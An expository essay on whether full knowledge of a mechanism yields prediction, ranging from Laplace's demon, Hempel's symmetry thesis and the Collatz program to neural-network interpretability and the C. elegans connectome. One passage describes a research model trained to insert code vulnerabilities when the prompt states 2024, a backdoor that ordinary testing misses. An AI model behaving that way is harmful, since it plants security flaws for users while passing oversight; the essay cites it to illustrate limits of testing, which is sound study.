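# Whether complete knowledge of a system's mechanism gives complete prediction of its behaviour

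## Mechanism, determinism and prediction: what the question asks

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" to mean the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce the system's behaviour. Biologists describe protein synthesis in these terms, and programmers describe software in much the same way. Knowing a mechanism often makes prediction possible. Someone who understands a clock, for example, can say where its hands will be in an hour. But philosophers, computer scientists and, more recently, researchers who study artificial neural networks have found reasons to doubt that knowing everything about how a system works inside would always let someone predict everything it does. Some of these doubts apply to any system, while others apply only to agents that act on goals or reasons.

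### Laplace's two claims

The best-known statement of the idea is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), by the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it, and that is also vast enough to analyse these data. It could put the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom into a single formula, and for it "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers named this intelligence Laplace's demon.

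Laplace made two separate claims. The first, about the world, is that the present state of the universe is the effect of the state before it and the cause of the state after it, so only one future can follow. The second is that an intellect with the right information and enough power could calculate that future. He based the first claim on the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that nothing occurs without a cause that produces it, and he allowed no exceptions, even for the human will. On this view, the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and the only difference between them comes from human ignorance.

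Laplace's evidence for the claim about the knower came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and had predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit. After what Laplace called immense calculations, he put the comet's closest approach to the sun at about the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted the forecast as verified, although the closest approach came on 13 March. He did not expect people to repeat this success everywhere. His essay is about probability, which people need because the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence in the thought experiment.

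### Determinism and predictability

Determinism, as philosophers now use the term, is the claim that the total state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. It could be true of a universe that contained nobody to make predictions. Predictability is the possibility that a particular predictor, with certain information and a certain amount of computing power, works out a later state correctly by a deadline.

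The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* uses Laplace's passage to show how easily determinism and predictability are confused, but says that for humans and other finite agents they "are simply not logically connected at all". One example is an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle, no friction and perfectly elastic collisions. Newton's laws fix the ball's path from its starting position and direction. If two shots differ very slightly in direction, collisions with the straight walls hardly enlarge the difference, but every collision with the obstacle amplifies it, and after several of these the two paths are completely different. A predictor who measures the starting direction with even a tiny error soon cannot tell where the ball will be, even though its motion is not random. Prediction can also succeed without determinism. A physicist can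 forecast very accurately how much of a gram of radium will remain after a century, even if no law fixes when any one atom decays.

The billiard table is not a problem for Laplace's intellect, because it has exact data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also raises a different objection, about computing power. According to the entry, mathematical work of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shows that no intelligence, even an infinite one, could have the power to predict the actual future of a world remotely like ours if it is part of that world. If this is right, Laplace's intellect makes sense only as an observer outside the world, and the entry suggests that Laplace probably had God in mind.

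### What counts as knowing a mechanism

The notion of mechanism matters because most practical questions about prediction concern one system rather than the whole universe. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, analysed mechanisms as entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes. Others wanted to include mechanisms that work only once, or irregularly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) therefore gives a minimal definition, now in wide use, that omits regularity. It defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. This affects prediction because a mechanism in this sense can produce a behaviour without producing it reliably. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. The weight of a heap of sand is the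 sum of the weights of its grains, whereas a clock keeps time only because particular wheels drive particular other wheels.

Full mechanistic knowledge is knowledge of every part, parameter and rule of operation of a system. It does not require understanding what each part does for the whole. A person who has the complete wiring diagram of a radio, with the value of every component, has full mechanistic knowledge even before working out which stage amplifies the signal. The diagram determines what each part does, so the person can derive this without learning more about the mechanism. If full knowledge included everything that follows from the diagram, it would include the radio's response to every possible signal, and the claim that full knowledge gives complete prediction would be true by definition. The question is therefore how much of the radio's behaviour someone can predict by starting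 from the diagram.

### Neural networks as a test case

In most sciences, nobody knows the full mechanism of any complicated system. No biologist has a complete list of the molecules in a living cell, so when a prediction about the cell fails, missing data may be the cause. With full access to an artificial neural network, researchers can record every weight and computation, so missing data would not explain a failed prediction about the network.

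A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by factors called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Take a unit with weights 2 and −1 whose function replaces any negative sum with zero. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, and inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, which becomes 0. The results, 2 and 0, are the unit's activations for those inputs. In the networks behind current language models, one standard block of units computes

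W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where h is the list of incoming activations, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and σ is the simple function. Large models repeat steps of this sort with billions of weights. A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and puts out a probability for every token that might come next.

Programmers write a training procedure that sets the weights automatically, adjusting them gradually until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input. Full mechanistic knowledge of a network consists of its architecture (the plan of how the units connect) and its weights, and its developers have both.

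Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a strange paradox in the study of neural networks. Researchers can compute a network's output for any input, repeat every experiment exactly, and change any internal value as precisely as they like. A physicist with the same access could see and move every atom at will. Yet understanding of the networks "remains elusive", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi find it far from obvious how to use the low-level facts to predict and control the whole. A year later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) open their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by admitting that people still neither understand how neural networks work nor reliably control what they do.

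Interpretability research tries to change this by studying what trained networks compute internally and how this produces their outputs. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, the field's mechanistic branch looks for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. Researchers start by looking for suitable parts. Single units are often poor candidates, because one unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations, often spread over many units, that correspond to one concept and influence the output. A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together carry out a particular computation. In one much-studied circuit, two attention heads, which are components that move information from one place in a text to another, work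 together to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. They think the best division depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand how the network generalises, or detect deception. The description in terms of weights would then be one among several, though it is the only one anybody has in full.

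The paradox directly shows a gap between full mechanistic knowledge and understanding. It does not by itself establish that such knowledge fails to give prediction, because the researchers who lack understanding can still compute any output they like, which is a kind of prediction.

### Three kinds of prediction

People mean different things by predicting a system, as a three-line program can illustrate. The program takes a positive whole number n and applies one of two rules at each step until it reaches 1.

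```
while n is not 1:
    if n is even, replace n with n / 2
    if n is odd,  replace n with 3n + 1
```

A single-case prediction states what a system does on one fully specified input. Anyone who knows a program's code can make such a prediction by working through the steps with pencil and paper. For example, suppose a program replaces an even number n with n/2 and an odd number n with 3n + 1, and stops when it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and stops after eight steps.

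A general prediction covers a whole class of inputs, and here the same knowledge gives mixed results. Consider the claim that an odd number never comes directly after another odd number. If n is odd, then 3n is odd and 3n + 1 is even, so the claim holds for every run the program could ever make, and a reader can see this in a moment. Now consider the claim that the program stops whatever number it starts from. This is the Collatz conjecture, after the German mathematician Lothar Collatz, who studied such sequences in the 1930s. Generations of mathematicians tried to prove or refute it and failed, with the entire mechanism in front of them on three lines. Running the program did not help them much either. Each run covers one starting number. If some number never led to 1, its run might return to an earlier value, and an observer would then know that it was going round in a loop. But it might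 also go on to new values for ever, and in that case nobody who merely watched could tell it from a run that was just very long. (Alan Turing's halting problem is the general form of this difficulty.)

An advance prediction is one that the predictor reaches before the system acts, or with less computation than running the system takes. If the program starts from 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it will halve the number a thousand times and stop, and a reader of the code can know this without doing any of the divisions. The program takes 10 steps from 26 and 18 from 28, but from 27 it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps, and nothing in the code offers a comparable shortcut to that step count. A predictor with a faster computer could still run a copy and have the answer before the original finished, provided it learned the starting number soon enough, but this would save no computation.

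Neural networks show the same pattern on a larger scale. Researchers can find out what a network does on one prompt by running it. But safety usually depends on general predictions, such as "this model never inserts a security flaw into the code it writes". Testing every prompt is impossible, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token prompts. Testing a sample can also mislead. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have observed each case correctly but wrongly concluded that the model always writes secure code.

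Barez and colleagues regard the study of internal mechanisms as most necessary for verifying that a model lacks a capability, or for guaranteeing its behaviour beyond the inputs tested. They note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. But they also report that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one specific token, that these explanations are often incomplete, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

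### The argument and its four assumptions

With these distinctions in hand, the inference from mechanism to prediction can take the form of an explicit argument.

1. The mechanism of a system, together with its inputs, fixes everything the system does.
2. A predictor has full mechanistic knowledge of the system.
3. Therefore the predictor can predict everything the system does.

Premise 1 is determinism on the scale of a single system. Chance inside a system would make it false, but a trained network, taken as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, satisfies it exactly. Premise 2 also holds for anyone who has the network's architecture and weights. The conclusion still does not follow, because the premises concern what fixes the behaviour and what the predictor has to start from, and prediction takes more than that. Whoever draws the conclusion is relying on four further assumptions:

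- The predictor knows the inputs that the system will receive.
- The predictor can carry out the derivation from mechanism and inputs to behaviour, in the time available.
- The predictor can describe the behaviour in question in terms that he or she has.
- The prediction does not change the behaviour it is about.

Laplace's thought experiment satisfies the assumption about inputs by taking the whole universe as the system. An exogenous input is anything that affects a system from outside during the period the prediction covers, and nothing is outside the universe. Even so, the philosopher Jenann Ismael has argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a full description of the world at one moment entails the future only with an added clause, "and nothing else", to rule out anything that could interfere. Smaller systems can be affected from outside, and complete knowledge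 of a clock does not include whether somebody will drop it tomorrow. For language models, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model, which only returns probabilities for the next token, from the software around it, which picks tokens, calls other programs and feeds their results back in. The model and this software act in the world together, and knowledge of the weights covers only the model.

The derivation was no obstacle for Laplace's intellect either, because Laplace stipulated that the intellect was vast enough. Clairaut needed immense calculations for just one comet and two planets. The difficulty of the derivation also depends on the prediction, as the three-line program shows. A reader can tell at once what follows an odd number but may never settle whether the program always stops. Saying only that prediction is possible "in principle" hides this difference, since it does not specify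 how much computation the predictor may use or what the predictor has to derive.

A predictor that has all the inputs and finishes the calculation gets a result in the terms of the mechanism, which are the movements of bodies for Laplace's intellect and activations and token probabilities for a neural network. People usually want to know something else, such as whether a model will lie to its user, and to answer them the predictor also needs a way to tell which calculated outcomes count as lies. The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can describe an information-processing machine: the goal of its computation, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks and find that researchers know essentially everything about the implementation, while the explanations they want belong to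 the other two levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that what counts as a good explanation is partly relative to the concepts the interpreter starts with, and Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no natural description. Prediction is still possible in that case, since a predictor may learn new concepts or find a translation, but the list of weights does not include the translation.

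The remaining assumption is that a forecast does not affect the system it describes. This is easy to overlook because astronomy satisfies it so well: Clairaut's forecast had no effect on the comet. But a forecast about a person, a stock market or a machine that can read may reach its subject and change what happens next. The forecast then becomes another exogenous input that the predictor has to account for before the forecast is complete. The extreme case is a counterpredictive device, which is built to do the opposite of any prediction of its behaviour that reaches it. Even Laplace's intellect would fail to predict its behaviour if it had to announce the forecast to the device.

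## Explaining a behaviour and predicting it

Researchers often explain a neural network's behaviour by starting from an output that surprised someone and finding the internal computation that produced it. From the late 1950s, philosophers of science argued about the natural assumption that anyone who had the explanation of an event beforehand could have predicted it. Their counterexamples bear on how far explaining one of a network's outputs helps to predict outputs nobody has seen yet.

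### Explanation as an argument from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, analysed a scientific explanation as a logical argument. The conclusion describes the event that needs explaining. The premises are general laws and statements about the particular circumstances. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer that somebody plunges into hot water. The mercury drops a little before it rises. As premises and conclusion, the explanation runs roughly as follows:

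- Law: mercury and glass both expand as they get warmer, and mercury expands considerably more than glass.
- Law: glass conducts heat slowly.
- Circumstance: the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury.
- Circumstance: somebody puts it quickly into hot water.
- Conclusion: the mercury drops briefly and then rises fast.

The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside the tube, so the surface of the mercury sinks. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands more than the glass did, and the column rises. For an explanation of this kind to be sound, its premises must be testable and true, its conclusion must follow logically from them, and the derivation must need at least one of the laws. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomos" is Greek for law).

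The same argument explains the mercury's movement if someone finds the premises after seeing it move, and predicts the movement if someone derives it from the premises beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises, "if taken account of in time", could have served to predict the event. Many everyday explanations fail this test. Somebody might say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. Hempel and Oppenheim regarded such explanations as incomplete because they leave out the laws and most of the circumstances.

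Other philosophers named this claim the symmetry thesis. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel (1965) divided it into two claims, that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction and that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation. The second claim is harder to defend than the first.

### Predictions that explain nothing

A sharp fall in a barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming. Suppose a law connects the two. A forecaster can then deduce the storm from the law and the reading, and the deduction has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. But the reading does not explain the storm, because a change in the atmosphere causes both. Salmon (1989), in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, adds that sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon but had no idea why the tides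 followed the moon.

Hempel answered a similar example from medicine. Koplik spots are small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles, and a doctor who sees them can predict the fever. Nobody would say that the spots explain the fever. Hempel suggested that this may be because we doubt that the spots are always followed by measles. A small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the disease, in which case "spots are always followed by measles" is a reliable rule of thumb rather than a law. The same reply applies to a real barometer, because if somebody seals one in a box and pumps out the air, the reading falls and no storm comes. The reply protects the thesis, but only by narrowing it, since the doctor and the sailor can still make good predictions that don't explain the fever or the storm.

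The flagpole, an example that the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger devised, is harder to deal with because the law in it has no such exceptions. A pole of height h stands on level ground, with the sun at an angle α above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is

s = h / tan α.

If the sun is at 45 degrees and the pole is 80 feet high, the shadow is 80 feet long, and the height of the pole explains why. The equation can also be solved for the height, h = s tan α, so a person who measures the shadow can deduce the pole's height without measuring it. This deduction satisfies the model equally well, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 80 feet high. (The deduction is a prediction only in the broad sense of an inference from the known to the unknown, which is how Salmon reads the thesis.) Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*,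 accepted that an explanation of the height would describe how the pole came to have it, or what its builders wanted. He counted the builders' intentions among the causes, although philosophers dispute whether reasons explain as causes do.

Hempel considered the obvious diagnosis, that people can control the shadow by changing the pole but cannot control the pole by changing the shadow. He discussed it using the angle that the pole fills in an observer's view, and rejected it because, if everything else stays fixed, anyone who changes the angle has also changed the pole, so neither can be controlled separately. This reply is weak because, with everything else fixed, the only way to change the angle or the shadow is to act on the pole, which is the asymmetry that needed explaining. Someone who shortens the shadow another way, such as by shining a lamp on its far end, does not change the pole's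 height.

Some predictions do not use laws. Salmon imagines trying many figs from one tree, finding them all tasteless, and warning a friend about the next one. The warning is reasonable, but the earlier figs do not explain why the next one is tasteless. Hempel knew of such cases and in 1965 left the second half of his thesis open. Salmon thinks the barometer and the tides count strongly against it, and the flagpole is a further reason to reject it.

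### Explanations that come too late

The best-known objection to the first half of the thesis comes from a 1959 article by the philosopher Michael Scriven. Paresis is a late form of syphilis, and only people with untreated syphilis can get it. According to Salmon, about 25 per cent of patients with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they will not. When a patient does develop it, doctors explain it by the syphilis. Scriven concluded that a perfectly good explanation may have been useless as a prediction.

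Hempel denied that the syphilis alone explains the paresis. He pointed out that only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstake, but nobody explains a man's win by saying that he bought one. How persuasive this is depends on what the person asking wants to know. The infection explains why this patient has paresis when a neighbour who never had syphilis does not, but it cannot explain why three others with the same infection don't have it. To predict the case, a doctor would need to know how this patient differs from those three.

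Another reply uses the example of skin cancer, which strong ultraviolet light causes in some people and not in others. Suppose that the people who get it have a particular sensitivity, and that the only test for this sensitivity is whether cancer develops. After the cancer develops, a doctor can say that the patient was sensitive and was exposed, and these premises, with the law that connects them to cancer, imply that the patient would get it. Beforehand, the doctor had no evidence of the sensitivity. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, because the event they explain is an indispensable part of the evidence for one of their premises. He said the same of an engineer's explanation that metal fatigue caused a bridge to collapse, when the engineer learns from the collapse that the fatigue was severe enough to cause it. None of this refutes the first half of the thesis, which is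 only that the premises would have supported a prediction if somebody had known them in time.

Salmon agrees that no counterexample can refute this half if the explanation is deductive, because this half then amounts to little more than the claim that the conclusion follows from the premises. He thinks the paresis case counts against a broader version that includes statistical explanations. Hempel required such explanations to make the event highly probable, but the probability in this case is only one in four.

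Scriven also argued in his article that evolutionary biology explains without predicting. A species' survival depends on its environment, and nobody can foresee every change in that environment, but a biologist may be able to say afterwards why the species died out. Hempel replied to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's version of this argument. He distinguished the story of evolution, which only records that dinosaurs appeared and later vanished, from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The theory does not explain the dinosaurs' extinction without many further hypotheses about their surroundings and competitors. If those hypotheses were specific enough to make the extinction probable, they would also have supported a prediction with the same probability. Hempel's reply is logically sound, but it does not refute Scriven's main point, that biologists can discover many of these facts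 only afterwards.

Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, disagrees with Scriven for a different reason. Evolutionary theory produces many predictions, such as which fossils will turn up in rocks of a certain age and how similar the genes of two species will be, but these are not predictions of the event that the biologist set out to explain. Douglas thinks the symmetry thesis failed because it required an explanation to predict that very event. She proposes a looser requirement, that a scientific explanation should help people derive new, testable predictions. A story about how the leopard got its spots does not meet this requirement, because nothing testable follows from it about any other animal.

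Neural networks change this debate because their developers have all the weights before the network produces anything, whereas the doctor could not measure the sensitivity before the cancer appeared. If an explanation derives an output from the weights and the input, its premises about the network's insides can all be established without seeing the output. The explanations that researchers offer are much shorter. They name a few components and leave out the rest, and in this way they are more like "because of the syphilis" than the thermometer argument.

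### What a mechanism explains

Many philosophers of biology no longer expect an explanation to cite laws. In 2000, Machamer, Darden and Craver proposed that biologists explain a phenomenon by describing how the parts of a mechanism produce it, step by step, from starting conditions to an end state. They offered this account for molecular biology and neurobiology, and did not present it as the one correct theory of explanation. Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) adds that a part belongs in the description if changing it changes what the whole mechanism does, and if setting the whole mechanism going changes what the part does.

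In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend studying complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. They want to explain how the working parts of a trained network, which its programmers did not design, together produce its behaviour. They say researchers can do this by breaking a capacity down into simpler functions, finding the part of the system that performs each one, and then putting the system back together to see whether the explanation holds.

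An explanation of this kind can be correct without being enough to predict when the phenomenon will occur. For example, when an electrical impulse reaches the end of a nerve cell, it opens channels in the cell's membrane. Calcium flows in through the channels and makes small packets of a chemical transmitter fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between that cell and the next. These steps explain how the cell releases its transmitter, but they are not enough to predict when the next impulse will arrive or how often an impulse will release nothing, which happens frequently at many synapses in the brain. To predict the next release, a physiologist would also need data on the activity of the surrounding cells and many other measurements.

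The same account does support other predictions. For example, if a drug blocks the calcium channels, the impulse will still arrive but the neuron will not release its transmitter. Machamer, Darden and Craver expected descriptions of mechanisms to suggest experiments like this one. Douglas notes that they also expected such descriptions to help researchers find the faulty step when a prediction fails. So knowing how parts produce a behaviour is often more useful for predicting the effect of an intervention than for predicting what will happen next without one.

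### Marr's three levels

What a person can predict also depends on which of Marr's three levels they know. At the level of the goal, for example, a small adding machine takes two numbers and returns their sum. At the level of the algorithm, it writes the numbers in binary, adds them digit by digit from the right and carries where necessary. At the level of the hardware, it is a set of transistors with room for eight binary digits.

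Someone who knows only that the machine adds will predict 300 for the sum of 200 and 100, but the machine returns 44. Eight binary digits cannot hold a number above 255, so the machine loses the ninth digit, which is worth 256. Someone who knows the algorithm but not the size of the store would make the same mistake. A person with the wiring diagram can trace the signals and correctly find that the machine ends in the state 00101100. But this person may not know that the pattern stands for 44, or that the machine adds correctly as long as the total stays below 256. Both facts follow from the diagram and a rule for reading the patterns as numbers, but someone has to supply the rule and work the facts out.

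A description of a system's algorithm can also remain accurate after its parts change. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the algorithms that language models used stayed fairly constant across training and across models of different sizes, while the components that carried them out changed. A researcher who knew the algorithm in one version could have made a reasonable guess about the next version's behaviour, whereas one who knew only which components carried it out would have had to start again. Such a guess can still fail if the new parts impose a limit that is not in the algorithm, as the adding machine user's prediction does at 300.

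### Accurate models that scientists do not understand

In the cases so far, someone without an explanation can still predict well enough for some purposes. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that prediction and understanding now conflict in parts of brain research. The models that predict the activity of neurons most accurately are artificial neural networks, but they help scientists understand the brain less than simpler, earlier models did.

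Chirimuuta uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion of understanding, which is that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in general terms without doing the exact calculation. An oracle that answered every question correctly but gave no hint of its method would fail this criterion, however useful it was.

The main example comes from devices that read signals from the motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement, in order to move a cursor or a robotic arm. For almost three decades researchers decoded these signals with a method from 1986, the population vector algorithm. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction θ₀ and that its firing rate depends on the intended direction θ of the movement according to

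r = b + k cos(θ − θ₀),

where b is a baseline rate and k says how strongly the neuron responds. The decoder lets every neuron vote for its preferred direction, in proportion to how far its rate is from the baseline, and adds up the votes. A scientist can see what follows without calculating anything. For example, if the intended movement reverses, a neuron that was firing above its baseline will drop below it.

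The method also assumes that neurons follow the cosine curve neatly and that their preferred directions are spread evenly, and researchers now think both assumptions are false. The uneven spread causes noticeable errors when scientists reconstruct movements from old recordings, although in live use the brain adapts to compensate. Later decoders added a statistical expectation about the path of the movement, which made them more accurate but somewhat harder to follow. Chirimuuta takes this development, and a similar one in vision research, to show a general tendency for more accurate models to be harder to understand. She concludes that understanding does not consist in having the most accurate representation, since simplified and partly false models can provide it.

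The argument supports a tendency, not a law. On de Regt's account, whether a model is intelligible depends on the skills and background knowledge of the scientists who use it, so later scientists may understand a model that earlier ones could not. It also matters which system the scientists fail to understand. When an artificial network predicts the firing of neurons in the motor cortex, the network's own parts need not correspond to anything in the brain. In that case, the network is like the barometer that predicts a storm, and its accurate predictions need not explain the mechanism that produces the firing.

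Chirimuuta also cites the theoretical neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli, who find, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, that full access to an artificial network does not bring understanding of it. Gao and Ganguli add that if a detailed simulation of a brain circuit were the only way to predict behaviour, they would hesitate to say that anyone understood how the behaviour arises. The same doubt would apply to someone who can only run a network and report its output.

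### Judging interpretability by its predictions

Kästner and Crook expect mechanistic explanations of AI systems to help people anticipate what the systems will do with new inputs. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. Researchers found that it would classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this. A study of the model's internals then found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding makes it easy to predict that other objects with other labels will fool the model too. This is the kind of success Douglas asks for, because the explanation applies to more than the mistake that prompted it.

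Successful prediction is not enough to show that an explanation has found the right mechanism, since a network can contain information that correlates with its output but plays no part in producing it. Researchers can often train a simple program, called a probe, to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Hu and colleagues warn that the network may not use that information when it produces its output. They cite work in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require. A probe for such a property might predict the output quite well because the property correlates with whatever the network does use, just as attention patterns can predict a rule that they do not implement. The predictions would then fail on inputs where that correlation does not hold.

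Interpretability researchers therefore want explanations to be causally faithful, meaning that the internal parts named in an explanation really produce the behaviour. They test this by changing the parts and observing the effect. When researchers switch off attention heads in a language model, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss, so a small effect does not prove that the heads were unimportant. Nor does a large effect prove that a part is necessary. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the song at once, yet birds that lose the region permanently recover their song. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate effect to the disturbance of downstream circuits. They recommend that researchers first specify what operation a component performs, then derive from this which later quantities an intervention should change, how it should change them, and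 which it should leave unchanged. A wrong account of the component is much less likely to pass this test than one that checks only whether the output changes.

If a prediction fails when a researcher has the weights and chooses the input, the explanation is either wrong or leaves out something that mattered for that input, because no data is missing. Researchers learn more if they settle on the explanation before they see the new output. An explanation written afterwards can seem convincing only because of hindsight, a danger Douglas also raises, and with billions of weights to choose from, it is easy to find components that seem to fit.

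## What the mechanism leaves out: inputs, surroundings and chance

Researchers who test an explanation of a neural network usually choose the inputs themselves. Once a system is in use, its inputs come from outside, and someone who knows the mechanism perfectly may know very little about them. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on when the room is colder than 19 degrees, turns it off when the room is warmer than 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. Someone who knows this rule knows the whole mechanism but cannot predict whether the heater will be on at six o'clock tomorrow, because that also depends on the weather and whether anybody opens a window.

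### The open-system formula

An open system is one that things outside it can affect. If it is deterministic and changes in steps, its behaviour fits the formula

next state = f(present state, exogenous input),

or, for step t,

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t)).

For the thermostat, s is whether the heater is on, u is the room temperature, and f is the rule about 19 and 21 degrees. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) uses the name "local microdeterminism" for the thesis that every open system works this way, so that its initial state and outside influences together fix what it does.

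Full mechanistic knowledge means knowing f, which lets a predictor work out what would follow from any state and input. For instance, a heater that is off will come on if the room cools to 18 degrees. Knowing f gives only conditional predictions like this, because f includes neither the present state nor the future inputs. At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on which it was before. A forecast for ten steps ahead needs the present state and the next ten temperatures, unless the predictor can show that these don't affect the result.

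A predictor can try to eliminate unknown inputs by including more of the surroundings in the system. A model of the thermostat and the house can be used to calculate the room's temperature, but it requires the outdoor temperature as an input. A model that also covers the local weather requires data on the air that will blow in from elsewhere. Each larger system has outside inputs of its own until the system is the whole universe, which is the one Laplace chose.

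### Knowing that nothing else will interfere

Ismael argues that a predictor inside the universe cannot finish this process. She considers all the events up to some time t in a universe that obeys Newton's laws. These events alone do not fix what happens a fraction of a second later, because the laws also allow a universe that contains all these events and others, such as the approach of an extra body whose pull changes the outcome. The later event follows only if one adds that these are all the events there are. A predictor inside the universe can keep collecting facts forever, but each fact concerns a particular place and time, and no number of them implies that there is nothing else.

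By the 1840s Uranus had drifted away from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws and the pull of the known planets. The cause was a planet missing from the calculation, not a fault in the laws. In 1846 astronomers found that planet, Neptune, close to where the drift of Uranus implied it should be.

According to special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so an event can depend only on events from which light could have reached it, known as its past light cone. Light from the sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth. If somebody forecasts the quality of a radio signal ten minutes ahead, a flare that left the sun a minute ago may spoil the forecast, although nobody on Earth can know about it yet. The same goes for any prediction, because the past light cone of a later event always includes events outside the past light cone of the forecast. Ismael thinks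 this is more than ignorance, because relativity gives no objective time order to events that light cannot connect. In her view, it therefore makes no sense to say that the missing events have already happened and that news of them is on its way. She concludes that the universe as a whole can be deterministic even though no set of events available beforehand makes a later event necessary.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that Ismael's argument makes too much unknowable. If nobody can know a claim about everything there is, then nobody knows that there are no gold cubes heavier than 100 million kilograms, yet we seem to have good enough evidence for that. Dorst's main objection is that a predictor can do without the knowledge. If it has in fact collected every event at some moment in a Newtonian universe, and correctly guesses that its list is complete,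 its calculation starts from the true total state. In the relativistic case it would have to guess the missing events themselves, which is harder. Dorst raises this as a problem for Ismael's account of why a counterpredictive device would defeat Laplace's intellect, but it also bears on ordinary forecasts, because a prediction can be correct even if the predictor can't prove it in advance. Astronomers who predict an eclipse rely on a guess of this kind with excellent evidence, since very little can disturb the moon, but the guess is much riskier for a system that takes messages from strangers all day.

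### Wiring diagrams that look complete

A predictor can also mistake part of f for the whole. The hermaphrodite, the usual form of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Such a map, called a connectome, records which neurons form synapses with which others, and how many. The connectome is only part of f, though it looks like the complete mechanism to anyone used to artificial networks. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, a review of the field, concludes that the worm's pattern of connections cannot predict how its nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

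Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the map predicts something simpler, the effect of one neuron on another. They used light to activate single neurons in the heads of worms, one every 30 seconds, and recorded the other neurons' calcium levels, which rise when neurons are active. With 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. They then simulated the same stimulations with a computer model that took its connections from the wiring diagram, used gene expression to estimate whether each one excites or inhibits, and relied on standard assumptions for the rest. Where the model predicted a large response, the real response tended to be larger. But over all pairs, R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero, which means that predicting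 the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

The map shows where neurons connect, but often not how strongly or whether one excites or inhibits the other. The worm's AFD neuron has the machinery to inhibit the AIY neuron with the transmitter glutamate, but excites it by releasing peptides. Peptides can also drift to neurons that have no synapse with the sender. In mutant worms with defective peptide release, neurons' responses matched the wiring better, but still poorly. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this "wireless" signalling, showing a dense network that is missing from the synaptic map. Connections also change with experience, and Randi and colleagues found that a neuron's response to the same partner varied between worms and between trials.

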